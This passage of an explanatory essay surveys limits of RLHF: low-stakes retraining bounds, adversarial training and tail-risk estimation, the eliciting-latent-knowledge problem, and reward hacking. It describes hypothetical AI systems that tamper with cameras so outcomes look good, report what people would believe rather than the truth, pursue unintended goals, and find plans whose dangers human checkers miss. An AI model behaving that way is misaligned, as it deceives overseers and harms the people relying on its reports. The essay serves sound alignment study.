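Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from one decision, and $k$ is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from new data. Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on total loss after a million decisions is a million, which is the same as the worst possible loss. After ten billion decisions, the limit is 100 million, or 1% of the worst possible loss. If developers retrain 100 times as often, the limit falls to 1% after only a million decisions.

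To justify this, Christiano imagines replacing an aligned system's decisions with the real system's decisions one at a time. Each replacement reduces performance by some amount, and these losses add up to the total shortfall. Each loss comes from a decision that actually arose, so developers can train on that decision and don't have to anticipate difficult cases.

If this is right, the fact that use always differs from training isn't enough to make misgeneralisation fundamental, because collecting new labels and retraining are ordinary parts of RLHF.

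However, the mathematics guarantees this limit only for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano gives only a heuristic argument for expecting them to behave similarly. Retraining also doesn't always work quickly, as in the case of the robot that fresh comparisons failed to correct.

Christiano also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives. In RLHF, reinforcement learning works against this by making a language model's answers less varied, so underrated answers can drop out of the data.

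Christiano's largest assumption is a perfect objective, meaning a training signal that measures the true value of each decision. He accepts that developers can't compute this. His argument removes most of the difficulty of distribution shift but not the difficulty of finding a good objective. In RLHF, the objective comes from people's judgements, so retraining can make the reward model agree with those judgements on new answers but can't correct mistaken judgements.

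A commenter under the post considers existing techniques good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, but doesn't expect anything close to a formal proof. Even fully solving this problem would have limited value if people didn't understand what the system was doing. Christiano points out that things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which people could evaluate.

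### When one mistake is too many

Retraining doesn't help if the first serious error can't be undone. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) calls these situations high-stakes and argues that the goal in them is to avoid the worst failures rather than to improve average performance.

Christiano has called the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons why it might be impossible to align systems built with current methods. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation clumsily, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. He thinks eliminating benign failures is neither necessary nor possible, but he hopes developers can prevent malign ones.

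RLHF makes this distinction hard to maintain. Christiano's own example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the system competently pursues the wrong goal. A merely inaccurate reward model can therefore produce a malign failure once a capable policy optimises its score.

In adversarial training, which Ziegler and colleagues propose for high-stakes situations, developers generate examples that make a model fail and then train the model on them. They could do this for a reward model by searching for answers it overrates and asking people to label them. This is still RLHF, and it is the most direct form of better sampling. But the search has steeply diminishing returns if some failures are much harder to find than others. Christiano supposes that the $N$th failure takes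 $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years, but both might occur in a widely used system.

Developers could also estimate how often a system fails, including failures they haven't found. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, as a process $D$ that generates inputs $x$. The quantity to estimate is

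$$P_D\big(C(M(x))\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the system's output and $C$ checks whether it is catastrophic. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a red team that tries 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of finding nothing. A good estimate would reveal the risk anyway. But the estimate holds only for inputs like those the red team produces, so distribution shift remains a complication.

How cautious developers should be also depends on whether something is searching for their mistakes. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists being "optimized against" as one reason to assume that things will go as badly as possible. For example, if ten smart people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a plan whose danger they miss. An RLHF policy also optimises against its reward model, but it isn't a perfect adversary, because it can learn only from answers it tries and a KL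 penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. Choosing the best of 16 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than a long training run does, so neither average accuracy nor the worst imaginable error is the right standard for both.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The most practical evidence that the problem is tractable comes from two remedies that developers can use within RLHF. Tie training and using people's stated reasons both made models rely less on spurious features.

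However, the researchers had planted those features themselves, and features that no one has listed are harder to remove. Lamparth and colleagues also found that published corrections lacked the tests needed to show that a bias hadn't moved elsewhere. A defender of RLHF can reply that developers could run those tests.

Sometimes the reward depends on something that evaluators can't see. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes. That would have helped the people who judged a robot hand from one camera angle. But the reward model may still use the information incorrectly, as happened with the robot that had to scratch an itch.

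People can also overlook information that is in front of them. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always rates action A at 1. The evaluator rates action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and rates it 0. Comparisons therefore favour A 60% of the time, although B's average rating is 4. More comparisons would only confirm the wrong ranking. Numerical scores would show that B is better on average, but people find them harder to give and use them less consistently.

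Better sampling also costs money. Casper and colleagues classify the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, because varied and difficult examples, such as long conversations, take more effort to label.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" recommends "defense in depth", or combining several safety measures that fail in different ways. An imperfect reward model is less dangerous if something else catches its errors. But the paper warns that measures with different failures may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems also affect the alternatives. Experiments with ensembles support this warning, because separately trained reward models still shared some errors.

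In 2023 Christiano described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, so he doesn't present it as a complete solution either.

### Answers that people can't judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that more labels might never solve. An AI model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed a good result whatever really happened. The AI model may contain information about the tampering that people who see only the predicted video don't have.

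Developers could train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions using the prediction model's internal information. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in a room. One possible reporter, the direct translator, gives the answer that the prediction model's information supports. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

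| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, cameras working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, cameras showing a fake image | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, every label is correct and both reporters fit perfectly. If training produces the human simulator, the developer has a model that misgeneralises from correct labels. In the quality-and-length example, the developer could add a comparison in which the two features disagreed. Here, the reporters differ only in situations where people are wrong, so adding those situations with labels from people would favour the human simulator.

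Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training an AI on questions people answer correctly does not favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes. Which one the AI learns then depends on details of training that have nothing to do with truth. In the same way, a reward model could learn to reward either good answers or answers that people would believe are good.

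Some proposed solutions rely on the fact that a model of human beliefs should be useful for other tasks, such as predicting how uncertain people are, so developers could reject any reporter that is easy to adapt to them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a human simulator whose workings are deliberately obscured so that nobody can adapt it. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than direct translation, even the obscured simulator could be simpler and faster than the direct translator, in which case favouring simple or fast reporters wouldn't help either.

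This shows that training could fail, but not that it usually would. Ordinary training may never produce a deliberately obscured network, and a pretrained language model might represent facts more readily than one particular person's mistaken beliefs. No general argument rules out either possibility, so how serious the problem is for a given reward model has to be tested empirically.

Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, and another in which people missed security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants. They class people's inability to judge difficult tasks as a fundamental problem. This label fits their definition better than the one they give misgeneralisation, because a method that depends on human judgement can't correct an error that no human judge can recognise.

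Developers can help human evaluators by having another AI system point out errors. Casper and colleagues consider this promising but incomplete, because developers must then ensure that the assisting system is also aligned. They also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Developers can also wait for results before labelling a case. If the owner later opens the room and finds the diamond gone, that case gets a correct label. This works only for errors that come to light, and only when developers can wait.

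### Concepts beyond their original range

Christiano's problem has a correct answer that people don't know. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, describes a difficulty that could arise even if people knew all the facts. In *ALBA*, he criticises Christiano's proposal to start with a weak aligned agent and use it to build stronger ones that remain aligned.

Armstrong imagines a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. Someone uses it to train an agent with limited abilities. A more capable agent could create circumstances that nobody considered when defining the reward. Armstrong therefore doubts that "aligned" has a meaning independent of an agent's abilities. He still thinks Christiano's proposal is good in practice, and objects to it only in principle.

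Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons of ordinary lives that people value happiness. A capable system then finds a way to alter people's brains so that they feel content all the time. Some people would call this happiness, others wouldn't, and many might have no settled view. There may be no true reward in this case for the model to get wrong. If so, new labels would help decide what "happiness" means, and the result could depend on how labellers are asked.

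People already extend concepts to new cases, as courts do when they decide how an old law applies to a new technology. An RLHF developer could do something similar by asking people for judgements as unfamiliar cases arise. This is compatible with Christiano's low-stakes argument and depends on the same condition, that people can consider a new case before a system has acted on its own interpretation many times or irreversibly.

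### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Later work doesn't fit neatly under either label. *Alignment UKAISI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by Aran Nayebi, describes reward hacking as inevitable when the number of possible situations is large and agents have limited resources. He recommends concentrating on the most important situations and designing incentives well. He also argues that aligning a system with "all human values" won't work, but that a small set of values in strict order of priority can formally guarantee that a system accepts being switched off. On this view, a system can be protected against selected failures but not against all of them. Someone still has to choose which situations are important, and an unlisted feature could matter in one that nobody chose.

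The *generalization and caution agenda* attributes at least some AI failures, including false statements by chatbots and the possibility of rogue AI, to distribution shift. Its simplified argument is that developers would presumably not deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour in use suggests that the system's environment has changed. RLHF doesn't fit this account perfectly because the shift begins during training, as soon as the policy changes. Developers who rely on the reward model's scores may therefore deploy a system that was already behaving badly.

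In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues identified a limit on what developers can certify with fixed tests, and Moya and colleagues argued that there is also a limit on what they can correct by collecting more ordinary preference data. Both groups proposed responses that developers could use within RLHF.

Some developers are changing the method itself. DeepSeek's generative reward model still depends on some human annotations, so the system could count as RLHF under Casper and colleagues' definition. If the reward model generalises better, researchers could disagree about whether that is progress within RLHF or evidence that developers had to move beyond it.
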